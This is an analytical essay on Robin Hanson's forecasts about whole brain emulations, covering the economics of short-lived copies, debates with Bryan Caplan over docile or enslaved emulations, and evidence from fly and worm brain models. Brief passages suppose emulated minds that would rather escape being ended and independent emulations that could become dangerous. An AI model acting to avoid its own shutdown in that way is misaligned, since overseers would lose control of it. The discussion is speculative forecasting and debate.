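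At least one copy still has to rest. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagines a plumber who splits into a thousand copies at the start of each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end. The remaining copy spends the other 22 hours on leisure and sleep, and remembers a life of working two hours a day. Together, the thousand copies run for 999 × 2 + 24 = 2,022 hours and work for 2,000 of them, so the leisure and sleep add only about 1 per cent to the cost of the plumbing.

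A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias asked why emulations would have any leisure at all. The plumber example suggests that they might because rest adds little time per worker when a thousand workers benefit from it. Another commenter there imagines an emulation that spends a month in a simulated paradise and three weeks with a motivational coach, then saves its state. A copy of that state does each big job and then resets. The preparation takes about 1,220 subjective hours, which adds about seven minutes to each job when spread over 10,000 one-hour jobs. An employer could therefore afford to give the emulation it copies a much better vacation than most human workers ever get.

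Hanson estimates that short-lived copies cut costs by "a factor of two or three". The formula gives the same range if the continuing worker works 12-hour days. The factor is 2 if they work every day of the year, and about 3 if they work five days a week for 48 weeks. Compared with people who keep ordinary office hours, the saving would be larger than Hanson's estimate.

Carl Shulman, then a visiting researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, expects a larger gain. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that a firm could save an emulation's state regularly and make copies from the point when it was most productive. He thinks this might multiply productivity "severalfold" for tasks that take less than an hour. His figure includes both the benefit of working while fresh and the hours saved on rest.

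The curve fitted earlier to Pencavel's munitions records can be used to estimate roughly how much more a fresh copy would produce per hour. On that curve, a 72-hour week produces as much as about 53 fully productive hours, so a fresh copy would produce about 1.36 times as much per hour as the lawyer on the 12-hour schedule. Multiplying by 2.4 gives a total saving of about 3.3 times. The gain from freshness could be much smaller, because the curve comes from tired factory workers and the experiments on short breaks found no clear gain in output on mentally demanding tasks.

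### How long a copy should last

Each copy needs a briefing before it starts work. If it spends half an hour reading about the deal before a one-hour task, the firm pays for 1.5 hours of running time per hour of work. The saving falls from a factor of 4.6 to 3.0 against office hours, and from 2.4 to 1.6 against the 12-hour schedule. In general, a task of t hours with a briefing of b hours takes 1 + b/t hours of running time per hour of work. Compared with a lawyer on the 12-hour schedule who already knows the deal, a copy loses its advantage on a one-hour task once the briefing takes more than about 86 minutes.

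Shulman's remedy is to take a new snapshot after the briefing. One emulation reads the background to a merger for half an hour, the firm saves its state again, and ten copies each check a different part of the agreement for an hour. The ten hours of checking then take 10.5 hours of total running time, including the briefing. This works only when the tasks require the same background.

Long tasks spread the cost of a briefing over more hours, but a copy that works for long enough will get tired. Suppose its hourly output starts at 1 and falls by k each hour. Over t hours it produces t − kt²/2, and the firm pays for b + t hours. Output per hour of running is highest when

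t = −b + √(b² + 2b/k).

If the briefing takes half an hour and output falls by 5 per cent of its starting level each hour, the best working life for a copy is four hours. It shrinks to about 1.4 hours if ten copies share the briefing, and grows to about 9.5 if, without sharing, output falls by only 1 per cent an hour. The 5 per cent figure is illustrative, but a firm could measure the real one in a day of trials. Hanson expects many of these tasks to take about a subjective hour, and the calculation supports his estimate if copies can share briefings and their output falls by roughly 5 per cent an hour.

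A worker who never tired would have no best length of working day in this sense, and the firm would let it run for as long as there was work to do. So human fatigue would still influence the working day, even for copies that ended before they felt tired.

### What the firm loses

When a copy ends, everything it learned is lost except what it wrote down. Suppose a lawyer who keeps working improves by 1 per cent each week. After about 89 weeks she would be 2.4 times as productive as copies made from a file saved at the start, which cancels out the advantage they gain by not resting. The firm can avoid this by saving a new file from her every week or so, but the new copies will know only what she has learned, not what a thousand other copies discovered in the meantime.

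In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that an organisation that used only brief copies of one central emulation would innovate much less. It could instead keep many copies running and let each adapt to its own task, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The emulation that is best on average might also be much worse at each job than the best emulation for that job.

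Hanson's own example of a software developer illustrates the difficulty. The developer designs a large program, then splits into copies that each take one module, and these split again to write smaller parts. As the parts pass their tests, most of the copies end, until one is left, who in Hanson's words "wrote the whole system". But if there were ten modules of ten parts each, the remaining copy would remember writing only one part in a hundred. He would know the overall design but would have to read most of the code as if a colleague had written it. When the program needed repairs, the firm might wish it had kept some of the other copies.

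Short-lived copies therefore suit work that divides into separate pieces, needs little background and produces a result that others can use without knowing how it was reached. Good examples are checking leases and Hanson's errand of queuing at a government office. Forgetting is an advantage in some jobs. Hanson suggests counselling, auditing and law enforcement, where a copy could examine private records, report only whether it found a violation, and then end before it could reveal anything else it had seen.

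A firm would need continuing workers for research that builds on years of failed attempts, for managing people, and for most relationships with clients. A client who spent an afternoon explaining her family's finances would not want to repeat it to a new copy the next morning. Notes would help, but each new copy would have to spend time reading them, and they would get longer with every meeting.

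### Would anyone agree to be the copy that ends?

These savings matter little if the copies refuse to work. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines a contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her, and thinks she might agree if the copy would find its life worth living. That test is fairly easy to apply to a copy that will live for decades, but harder to apply to one that will exist for an hour and spend it reading a lease.

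Hanson's comparison with the partygoer who forgets an evening fits well for the lawyer who continues. She has lost an hour's memories and gained a finished contract. The comparison fits less well for the copy, because the partygoer wakes up the next morning, while the copy ends and the lawyer who continues split off from it before the work began.

How much this matters depends on what people care about in survival. Shulman cites Derek Parfit, who thought that what matters is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than identity. On that view, a copy that ends after an hour loses little, because someone with all but that hour of its memories lives on. A copy that ran for a month would lose more. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted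 or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. He notes that the survey did not ask about copies that exist side by side, which is the relevant case here.

A copy could also accept its end without thinking that it survives. Shulman compares it to a soldier who is willing to die for her country, and who might be willing to do so many times if other copies could take up her projects. That seems right for a cause the soldier believes in, but it's harder to imagine anyone feeling that way about commercial work.

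Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, disagreed about whether ending a copy is murder. One said it is not, as long as another copy remains. Another thought the question was more about psychology than metaphysics, since it depends on how a future society would come to regard the relationship between copies. The second view is more useful for forecasting, because a copy's behaviour will depend on what it believes about its end, whether or not the belief is true. Others doubted that the belief would be comfortable. One predicted that nearly everyone who knew emulation was possible would demand cryptographic proof that nobody would delete them, and another thought that Hanson's world repels people because it no longer treats the individual self as sacred.

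Hanson also says, in his reply to Shulman, that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they are created, and that this takes much less unusual selection than devotion to a clan would. But the lawyer who signs in the morning expects to wake up as any of several people, including one who will carry on, whereas by the afternoon a short-lived copy knows that it won't. People often break resolutions when far less is at stake, and Shulman accepts that copies who cared mainly about themselves would rather escape.

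The firm can switch a copy off without its consent, but it needs the copy to concentrate until then. With half an hour of briefing for a one-hour task, a reluctant copy would still be cheaper than a lawyer on the 12-hour schedule unless distress cut its output by more than about 38 per cent. Deliberate sabotage could do far more damage, so employers would have a strong reason to look for people to copy who wouldn't mind being switched off. Caplan guesses at Econlib that owners would copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life", and such people might have less to miss.

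Hanson suggests slow retirement as an alternative to frequent endings, which might be stressful. A retired emulation would run at perhaps a thousandth of its old speed, which costs very little per clock hour. A lawyer who had worked at 1,000 times human speed would retire at ordinary human speed. If savings doubled every month along with Hanson's economy, and the price of running stayed the same, a fund worth about 1,050 hours of running would support her indefinitely. She could easily save that over a career of a subjective century, but a copy that had worked for one hour could not come close to earning it. Retiring the copy at a thousandth of human speed would cut the fund to about one hour of running. That would still double the cost of its work, and the copy would experience only about nine hours in each calendar year.

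### A workforce that seldom rests

Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work. If they do, most working emulations could spend their whole lives in the first few hours of a good morning, though each would need sleep if it lived until night.

A forecaster who knew only how many hours people work would then badly underestimate what emulations could produce. Suppose a firm has enough hardware to run a million emulations continuously. If they all kept office hours, the firm would get 1.9 billion hours of work per subjective year. If it instead ran copies that each worked for one hour after a half-hour briefing, it would get 5.8 billion. To predict the output of those hours, the forecaster would need to know how well people work soon after resting. Experiments in which volunteers do a task for less than an hour are a better guide to that than statistics on annual working time, although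 none of the volunteers expected to stop existing when the session ended.

Even if no one agreed to be a short-lived copy, the need for rest would not limit total output. The firm could get the same work by running more continuing emulations, at 2.4 or 4.6 times the ideal cost. If the stock of hardware doubled every month, as Hanson's economy does, it would grow by those factors in about 39 and 67 days.

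Rest would slow work much more when a project depends on a single mind building up its understanding over months. Fresh copies cannot replace the mind that has followed the project throughout, and that mind has to sleep. Running it faster while it rests shortens the wait, but somebody still has to pay for every hour of rest.

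## Whether the people chosen for copying would be like other people

Research on hiring, fatigue and sleep describes ordinary workers, but the people employers chose to copy might be very different. In his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Caplan points out that Hanson reasons by analogy with people in general, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people they could find, who want little for themselves and serve without complaint. If they did, he says, most of Hanson's detailed predictions would be roughly the opposite of what happened. He also thinks Hanson greatly overstates how much a world of emulations would differ from a world of other AI.

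Caplan's emulations would be unlike most people but easy to predict. The emulated lawyer would accept any settlement her owner told her to, and no copy of her would ever rebel. To predict her behavior, a forecaster would study what owners want and learn little from surveys of how people usually behave. Caplan expects emulations like her to pose no serious threat to humanity, although he argues elsewhere that the more independent emulations Hanson describes would soon become dangerous.

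A lawyer chosen for docility would still have many human limits. She would read no faster than a defiant lawyer, and her attention would lapse just as badly after a week of short nights. Choosing people for docility would therefore distort forecasts about loyalty, family life and disputes more than forecasts about fatigue. Owners might also look for people who need unusually little sleep, but they would be limited to what some human already manages.

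### The most productive people

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that workers' hours and obedience have varied widely in the past. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average. Workers in rich countries today take orders that most foragers and farmers would have refused. Historians still use what they know about living people to understand people in the past, so Hanson thinks analogies to living people would also work for emulations somewhat more submissive than we are.

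This is a good answer if the chosen people are only somewhat unusual. Hanson argues against extreme docility on the grounds that employers want output, so the best guide to who would be copied is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says the most productive people he knows are "not remotely" robot-like. He says he had read dozens of articles on what goes with productivity at work, and none claimed that robot-like workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He asked Caplan to name workers who fit the description.

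However, today's most successful people may be a misleading guide to who would be copied. They had to compete for jobs, credit and promotion, which rewards people who push themselves forward. Hanson observes in *Alexander on Age of Em* that workers who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics. But those colleagues may get promoted without adding to the firm's output, and an owner who could copy anyone would have no reason to choose them for their ambition.

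The blogger Scott Alexander expects drugs and tweaks to leave emulations thinking only about their work. Hanson replies that a wandering mind helps a worker notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that breaks are a deeply rooted part of being productive. Experiments on short breaks support the claim about breaks only weakly. His point about wandering minds is plausible for a lawyer who has to spot a risk nobody told her to look for, but less so for one who checks a thousand identical leases.

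In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports finding no data on whether docile slaves produced more, so he looks at where docility fits among psychologists' five broad personality traits. It belongs to a cluster called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Passive people also tend to be more agreeable and less open to new ideas. Neurotic people tend to be less productive and agreeable people more productive, while the effect of openness depends on the job. These findings don't establish whether docility itself raises or lowers output. An owner could also look for someone both docile and calm, though that combination is less common.

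### Five pages at random

Caplan (2016) wrote that no standard academic theory predicts which people would be copied. He estimated that at least 90 per cent of Hanson's details would be wrong if owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves. He guessed that Hanson would rank at the 20th percentile for accuracy among tenured social scientists given the same task, but at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

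Hanson thought that most of his book did not depend on emulations being docile, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, then quoted and judged passages from each. For example, Hanson predicts that emulations, who never fall physically ill, might use temporary mental illness as an excuse to escape social pressure. Caplan objected that robot-like emulations would not make excuses. He concluded that Hanson was "only 80% wrong".

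Hanson counted 23 quotations. He set aside one that Caplan said he couldn't judge, one that turned on the meaning of "participate", and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Of the 19 left, Caplan disputed 12, or 63 per cent. Six of the 12 disputes were about docility, and Hanson says that without them Caplan would have found him only 31 per cent wrong.

That last figure assumes that Caplan would otherwise have agreed with all six passages. If we leave them out, he disputed six of the remaining 13, or 46 per cent. Hanson's count may also understate how much depends on docility. Caplan rejected a passage about product variety partly because he expected emulations to be robot-like, and one about human wealth because he expected them to own nothing. If we leave out those two as well, he disputed four of the remaining 11, or 36 per cent.

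The sample of 19 verdicts is small. Even if they were independent, a rate of 63 per cent would be compatible with a true rate of about 41 to 81 per cent across those chapters. The real uncertainty is larger because passages on the same page tend to share assumptions. Caplan also called three of the seven passages he accepted "very vague", so he may have accepted them because they ruled out so little.

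This check suggests that assumptions about docility and slavery caused about two-thirds of the disagreement. It cannot measure how accurate the forecasts are, because one party to the dispute gave all the verdicts and there were no emulations to compare the forecasts with. A fairer version would have several economists judge the same pages twice, once assuming that emulations are docile and once assuming that employers had copied people like today's most productive workers.

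### How extreme the chosen few would be

Suppose owners copy the 1,000 most productive people out of eight billion, or one in eight million. If productivity follows a bell curve, the group would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. If docility had a correlation of 0.3 with productivity, the group would average 0.3 × 5.3, or about 1.6, standard deviations above the mean in docility. A typical member would be more docile than nearly 95 per cent of people, but many offices of 20 people have someone like that. About one in 20 of the chosen thousand would still be less docile than the average person. If the correlation were −0.2, owners who selected only for output would get a workforce that averaged about 1.1 standard deviations below the mean in docility.

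For docility to become extreme, owners would have to select for it directly. Suppose they score each candidate as ability plus w times docility, measuring both in standard deviations, and suppose the two are uncorrelated. The best thousand would then average

- 5.3/√(1 + w²) in ability, and
- 5.3w/√(1 + w²) in docility.

With equal weights (w = 1), the group averages about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean in both ability and docility. Only about one person in 13,000 is that docile, but selecting for it lowers the group's average ability by about 1.5 standard deviations. If docility counts only a third as much as ability, the group averages 1.7 in docility, and its ability falls only from 5.3 to 5.1. Owners could therefore get fairly obedient workers with little loss of ability, but the workforce that Caplan describes would be worth the lost ability only if docility were very valuable.

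No one can check these figures against real people, because even a study of a million workers would most likely include nobody from the top one in eight million. Owners could also choose only from the candidates they could find and persuade, so the people they chose would probably be less extreme than the calculation implies.

### Fear as a motive

Caplan (2016), in *Slavery in the Age of Em*, expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks most people would not see emulations as human, and that most legal systems would therefore not treat them as human. The owners would decide which brains to copy and what life the copies woke up to. He says that without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner can't tell how much the worker can do. Copying would solve this problem, because an owner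 could threaten a few dozen copies with death, see what they achieve, and demand the same from all the others. Caplan sees little reason to fear that docile copies would organise a revolt.

Hanson objected that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical work. Caplan replied that research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not free to quit and feared execution if they failed, built a bomb quickly. This example shows that frightened people can do complex work, but it doesn't show that fear made them better at it, and American scientists who could resign had already built a bomb.

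The example also fits badly with Caplan's prediction of docility. Stalin needed physicists, and if terror could make able people work hard, an owner would have less need to look for docile ones. Ordinary people would be a better guide to a terrified emulation than to a robot-like one, because historians know a good deal about how people behave under threat.

Hanson, in *Oarsman Pay Parable*, explains why threats work better in some jobs than in others. A boss who can watch each oarsman on a galley can punish anyone who slacks. A boss who sees only when the ship arrives cannot tell laziness from bad weather, so an oarsman gains little by rowing hard. In symbols, a worker makes the effort only if

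pR > c,

where c is what the effort costs the worker, R is the difference between good and bad treatment, and p is how much the effort raises the chance of good treatment. If one oarsman's effort raises that chance by only one percentage point, R has to be more than 100 times c. Torture makes R larger, as Caplan says, but it also gives workers a motive for sabotage and makes it harder for them to think clearly.

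In complex jobs p is often small. The lawyer's owner may know from trials exactly how fast she can read, but not which clause in today's contract deserved a second look. Hanson concedes that owners would know a lot about the permanent abilities of large clans. But he says that when modern workers know things their bosses don't, those things are mostly details of their current job.

Copying would help with those details too, more than Hanson acknowledges. The owner could give the same contract to two copies from the same file and compare their work. Checking one contract in ten this way would add only 10 per cent to the cost of running the copies. But if the lawyer resented her owner, both copies might do the same part of the work carelessly, so a copy of somebody else would be a better check.

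Speed would make supervision harder. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey points out that a human owner who checked in once a day would leave fast workers alone for years of subjective time. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. The owner would need emulated overseers who ran as fast as the workers, and would then have to motivate the overseers.

### What slavery paid for

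Hanson reviewed research on slavery and found that owners usually treated slaves in skilled, urban and household jobs less harshly than field slaves. Some earned money and eventually bought their freedom. He attributes this to the complexity of their work. Caplan thinks household slaves fared better mainly because owners felt sympathy for people they saw every day, but he agrees that owners treated artisans and city slaves better because they could not easily tell how much those slaves could produce. The two economists disagree on whether copying would make complex work easy to judge.

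Hanson also says that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and estimates that they were about 10 per cent of the population in the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects this figure. Slaves made up at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. He also doubts Hanson's suggestion that credit market failures may have stopped owners from turning slaves into debtors, because historians have described well-developed credit markets that helped people buy slaves. These points weaken the claim that slavery stays uncommon where the law allows it, but they don't affect the evidence on skilled work.

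According to Econlib, economic historians have firmly established that slavery was profitable for the average American slave owner. That doesn't mean that coerced people produced more. An owner gains from enslaving a worker instead of hiring one if

W − K > D + M,

where W is the free worker's wage, K is the cost of keeping a slave, D is the output lost through coercion and M is the cost of guarding and supervision. When wages are well above the cost of keeping someone alive, slavery can pay even if it makes people less productive.

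In Hanson's economy, however, competition has pushed wages down almost to the cost of running the worker, so W − K is close to zero. Slavery then pays only if coercion raises output by more than supervision costs. A reader of Hanson's review imagines emulations that earn 0.1 per cent more than they need to survive, and notes that monitoring them could easily use up the whole gain. This is a strong reason to doubt that owners in that economy would want slaves, but it would be much weaker early on, before wages had fallen.

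The review contains slight evidence that buyers valued obedience, although Hanson gives it little weight. Buyers in the American South preferred slaves who were guaranteed not to run away. They also preferred slaves who already had artisan skills, so obedience was only part of what they wanted.

### Where the argument stopped

In *My Caplan Turing Test* (July 2016), Hanson tried to summarise Caplan's view accurately enough that Caplan would recognise it. Caplan accepted much of the summary and added a simpler reason to expect docility. Docile slaves are more profitable, he says, because their owners needn't spend resources frightening them. American owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason, and copying people who were already docile would be quicker.

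In a reply added on 28 July, Hanson says owners would put docility so far ahead of everything else only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, which would put slaves at a large disadvantage to free workers. If owners avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, he says, they would lose creativity and initiative, and slaves would again be at a disadvantage.

His reply works well against extreme docility, but owners don't need workers that docile. Judging by the selection figures, they might be able to choose people more obedient than about 95 per cent of the population with very little loss of ability. Such workers could still be creative, and a little extra obedience might be worthwhile even if rebellion were rare. They would also be similar enough to ordinary people for many of Hanson's analogies to hold.

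In October 2016 Caplan and Hanson debated in public at the Soho Forum, a New York debating series, but their topic was whether robots would eventually dominate the world and leave people unable to earn wages. Caplan (2016) says afterwards that he was most surprised by how weak a meaning Hanson gave to "dominate". Neither had cited a study that measured docility directly and compared it with output in complex work.

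### Who would choose, and what they would want

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so the first people copied would have to give up their bodies. He says in *Caplan Debate Status* that these people must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He imagines high earners volunteering at the peak of their careers, and later the most promising young children. Adults who volunteered would probably be ambitious and confident, not docile.

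Their consent may not protect the copies for long. A file can outlast its contract, and a new owner might never have met the person who was copied. Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery could change, and that copies of a single productive enslaved emulation could supply a whole industry with slaves. Matt Cederholm, another reader of Caplan's post, suggests that owners could copy people who enjoy servitude, in which case even requiring consent would not prevent a docile workforce.

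Much would also depend on whether owners sympathized with their emulations. Caplan expects people to treat them more like videogame characters than animals, and cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which characters change their attitude as soon as they learn someone is a machine. A reader replied that fiction is very weak evidence, and that people might find it hard to mistreat a machine that could beg for its life and write to its local representative.

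Owners might also care about things other than output. Hanson read advice that American slave owners wrote for one another in the 1800s, and concluded in *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition* that many of their rules had little to do with preventing shirking, theft or escape. Owners told slaves when to wash, what to wear and which church to attend, and usually beat those who disobeyed. Hanson suspects that the owners were mostly displaying their dominance. If owners of emulations also wanted to display dominance, they might choose the most docile people even if others would produce more.

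Hanson thinks strong competition would drive out such wasteful control, but existing firms give some reason for doubt. *Voice Without Say* (2013), a law journal article, claims extremely strong evidence that giving employees a real part in decisions raises productivity more than authoritarian management does. It also calls it a puzzle that the overwhelming majority of capitalist firms are still run traditionally. If the article is right, many owners prefer obedient workers even though obedience isn't what makes modern workers productive.

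Researchers could learn more about the value of docility before emulations exist by measuring how docile people in complex jobs are and checking whether the more docile workers produce more than equally able and calm colleagues. A clearly positive result would support Caplan, at least within the range of people studied. Once emulations existed, an owner could go further by giving the same month of negotiations to copies of a docile lawyer and to copies of an independent-minded one.

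Such a trial would not determine who controls the files. If the originals or their clans kept control, they could refuse to supply copies to an employer who mistreated them, and would have good reason to value members who could bargain. If outside owners held the files and the law let them do as they liked, a forecaster would need to know how much obedience the owners wanted and how much output they would give up for it.

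## Whether an inexact copy would still behave like a person

Even if employers copied typical people, research on people could fail to predict how the emulations behave if the copying went wrong. A flawed copy of the lawyer might behave like a different person, perhaps one with less patience. The lawyer's record would then mislead a forecaster, but surveys of people in general would still be useful. A worse error could produce a mixture of abilities and motives that no human has ever had, in which case neither her record nor the surveys would help.

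### What a scan can miss

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not the other ways neurons affect one another. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth counts about ten common chemical messengers and 200 less common ones that adjust how neurons respond. Neurons also influence their neighbours through weak electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg proposed in 2008 that scans of dead tissue, combined with experiments on living cells, could capture enough of this. Eth doubts it, and thinks engineers would need tiny probes that could record the chemistry inside a living brain.

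A wiring diagram can omit much of what determines how neurons signal, as research on the worm *C. elegans* shows. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Some of these chemicals act within seconds and others over hours. As of September 2025, no model of the worm included them.

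A human emulation would also need signals from a body. Glands outside the brain release stress hormones, so an emulation of only a lawyer's brain might stay strangely calm when a deal collapsed.

Learning rules are hard to check because models with different settings can behave identically at first. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, say that realistic models of networks of neurons remain "underconstrained" even with the best available data on connections. Suppose a cell's response equals a connection's strength times the cell's sensitivity. A strength of 3 and a sensitivity of 2 give a response of 6, as do a strength of 2 and a sensitivity of 3. If learning then adds 1 to the strength, the first model responds with 8 and the second with 9. Modellers with only a recording from before the learning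 could not tell which model was right.

### Why a short conversation is a weak test

An emulation with the wrong slow chemistry might still remember her childhood, joke with her husband and explain a merger clause. Her errors would appear later. Let T be how far the lawyer's suspicion of other people has moved from its usual level, in standard deviations of the population. Suppose it changes by the rule

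T(d + 1) = (1 − r)T(d) + b,

where d counts subjective days, b is a small daily push from a stressful job, and r is the fraction of the change that her brain undoes each day. With b = 0.02 and r = 0.1, the original's suspicion levels off at b/r, or 0.2 standard deviations above normal, which her colleagues would hardly notice.

If the modellers left out the recovery, r is zero and the copy's suspicion grows by 0.02 standard deviations every day. It rises by less than 0.001 during an hour's interview, by about 0.4 in three weeks, and by one standard deviation in about seven weeks. At 1,000 times human speed, those seven weeks take 1.2 hours.

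Every copy would drift in the same direction, so averaging over a thousand of them would not remove the error. But an employer could avoid most of the drift by using short-lived copies, since each starts again from the same saved file. Emulations that ran for years, such as managers and researchers, would change the most. If the employer made new files from them, later copies would start with those changes.

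### What models of small brains reproduce

Much of the evidence on how well an imperfect copy works comes from fruit flies. The 2024 Berkeley model treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, researchers activated virtual taste neurons and predicted which other neurons would respond. They also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and tested this by using light to activate neurons in living flies. Experiments confirmed most of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026).

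In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed the Berkeley model connected to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked towards food, stopped to clean dust off itself, and ate. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim, but the company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Signals from a few neurons in the brain model determine when the body turns, walks, grooms or eats. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, determine how the legs move. The team chose the links between brain and body by hand. Vision had little effect on what the fly did, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

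Training makes it hard to tell how much of the behaviour comes from the copied wiring. Minnick and colleagues cite an extreme case, in which researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body through a trained decoder, and the body walked like a fly. The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), in which a controller structured like a fly's wiring learns to move a body. Training can still produce informative models. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built a network from a fly's wiring and tuned the remaining values until it could do a visual task. The network then predicted how particular neurons in real flies respond.

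Minnick and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one adult female fly, using the Berkeley model's settings and no training. Before running it, they wrote down what would count as success for 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. Seven pathways passed, four failed, and the other four worked only with some addition or gave wrong or unclear results. In one that passed, sugar activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and adding a bitter taste suppressed that activity. The Berkeley team had set the strength of the model's synapses so that sugar would have this effect, but nobody had tuned the model for bitterness, and Minnick and colleagues had expected that part of the test to fail. One pathway that needed an addition was the escape signal, which reached the neuron that drives take-off only after the team added an electrical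 connection missing from the wiring diagram.

Some of the passes were also less impressive than they sound. Two of the seven pathways control steering, and they passed because they sent more drive to the legs on the expected side, but in the simulated body that extra drive turned the fly the opposite way from a real fly.

The team then placed the fly in nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, and it reached 95 per cent of the sources. When the team shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number of connections each neuron had, the fly reached only 18 per cent. The pattern of wiring therefore mattered, but mainly because it determined whether the fly found the smell attractive. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the fly's left and right and calculated the turn.

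Sensory feedback mattered just as much. When the team replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position and ignored what the fly sensed, the fly reached 2 per cent of the sources in an average arena. With its senses working, it reached 94 per cent from the same position. An accurate model of the lawyer's brain could likewise behave badly if its virtual body sent it the wrong signals.

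Eth expects an emulation to tolerate minor mistakes because brains withstand small disturbances. The fly model gives this some support. After the team removed a random 20 per cent of its neurons, the simulated fly still reached an average of 2.5 out of three sources in a simpler arena, where the intact fly reached all three. But when the team removed just the 1 per cent of neurons with the most synapses, it reached none, mainly because its legs barely worked. Scattered errors may therefore do much less harm than an error that affects one important type of cell.

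The learning experiments show how such an error could go unnoticed. The team let certain synapses weaken while the fly smelled an odour and received a punishment signal. All 20 simulated flies had gone to the odour before this training, and none did afterwards. Punishing the flies without the odour had the same effect, so they had not learned to connect the odour with the punishment, even though the first result looked like successful learning.

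In a real fly, an odour activates about 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that store odour memories. In the model, about two-thirds of these cells were active whether or not there was an odour. When Minnick and colleagues reduced one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original strength, the simulated flies avoided the odour only if it had accompanied the punishment. Both versions of the model would have passed a test that checked only whether punished flies avoided the odour.

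Models of the worm reproduce less of its behaviour, even though its nervous system is far smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues say that OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011, can produce basic crawling but does not yet match the worm's ability to follow chemicals or learn. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 neurons and zigzags towards a chemical. Its makers tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

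Another group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. An employer forecasting an emulation's habits does not need such exact predictions, but no one has yet shown that a worm model reproduces a worm's habits for days.

### From a fly to a human character

Even genetically identical flies have individual habits. Some prefer to turn left and others right, and the preference lasts for days. In worms of the same age and sex, as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals. Researchers could therefore test whether a model reproduces the habits of the particular animal whose wiring it copies.

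Minnick and colleagues compared their model with what biologists know about flies in general. Their 20 simulated flies had the same wiring and differed only in their starting conditions and random inputs. The model reproduced the effect of a bitter taste without being tuned for it, which gives some support to Hanson's claim that engineers can copy behaviour without designing it. The results provide very little evidence about whether a human emulation would keep the original person's honesty or sense of humour.

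Data from a larval zebrafish may soon allow a better test of individuality. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours during nine tasks, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected a map of the same fish's wiring within about a year. Researchers could then test a model built from that map against the fish's recordings. Even a good result would leave human personality mostly untested, because larvae that young show little individuality and the recording lasts only two hours.

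### Partial copies and neuromorphic AI

A project to copy a whole brain would probably produce useful parts first. Anyone who could copy the entire cortex could already copy a piece of it, and some of the brain's methods will be easier to work out than others. AI developers could use the methods they understood first to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person.

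Researchers are already looking for such uses. *From small brains to smart machines* proposes the worm's compact circuits as a reference for robot navigation. *OpenWorm* mentions the idea that feedback between senses and movement could help AI learn from less data. These proposals don't show that emulation research has sped up AI.

Engineers trying to emulate a brain could also end up building something closer to neuromorphic AI by accident. If they couldn't measure how the lawyer's synapses change with experience, they might train a substitute for that process until her copy did good legal work. The copy might act like the lawyer for an hour, then diverge as its synapses changed in ways hers wouldn't. Because competence is easier to measure than likeness, the training could improve the copy's legal work but also make the copy less human.

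According to Eth, Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of three routes to human-level AI. A system designed from scratch would be relatively orderly, so engineers would have a better chance of giving it the values they chose. An emulation would be messy but would inherit compassion and other human values from its original. Neuromorphic AI would also be messy, but it would not inherit those values.

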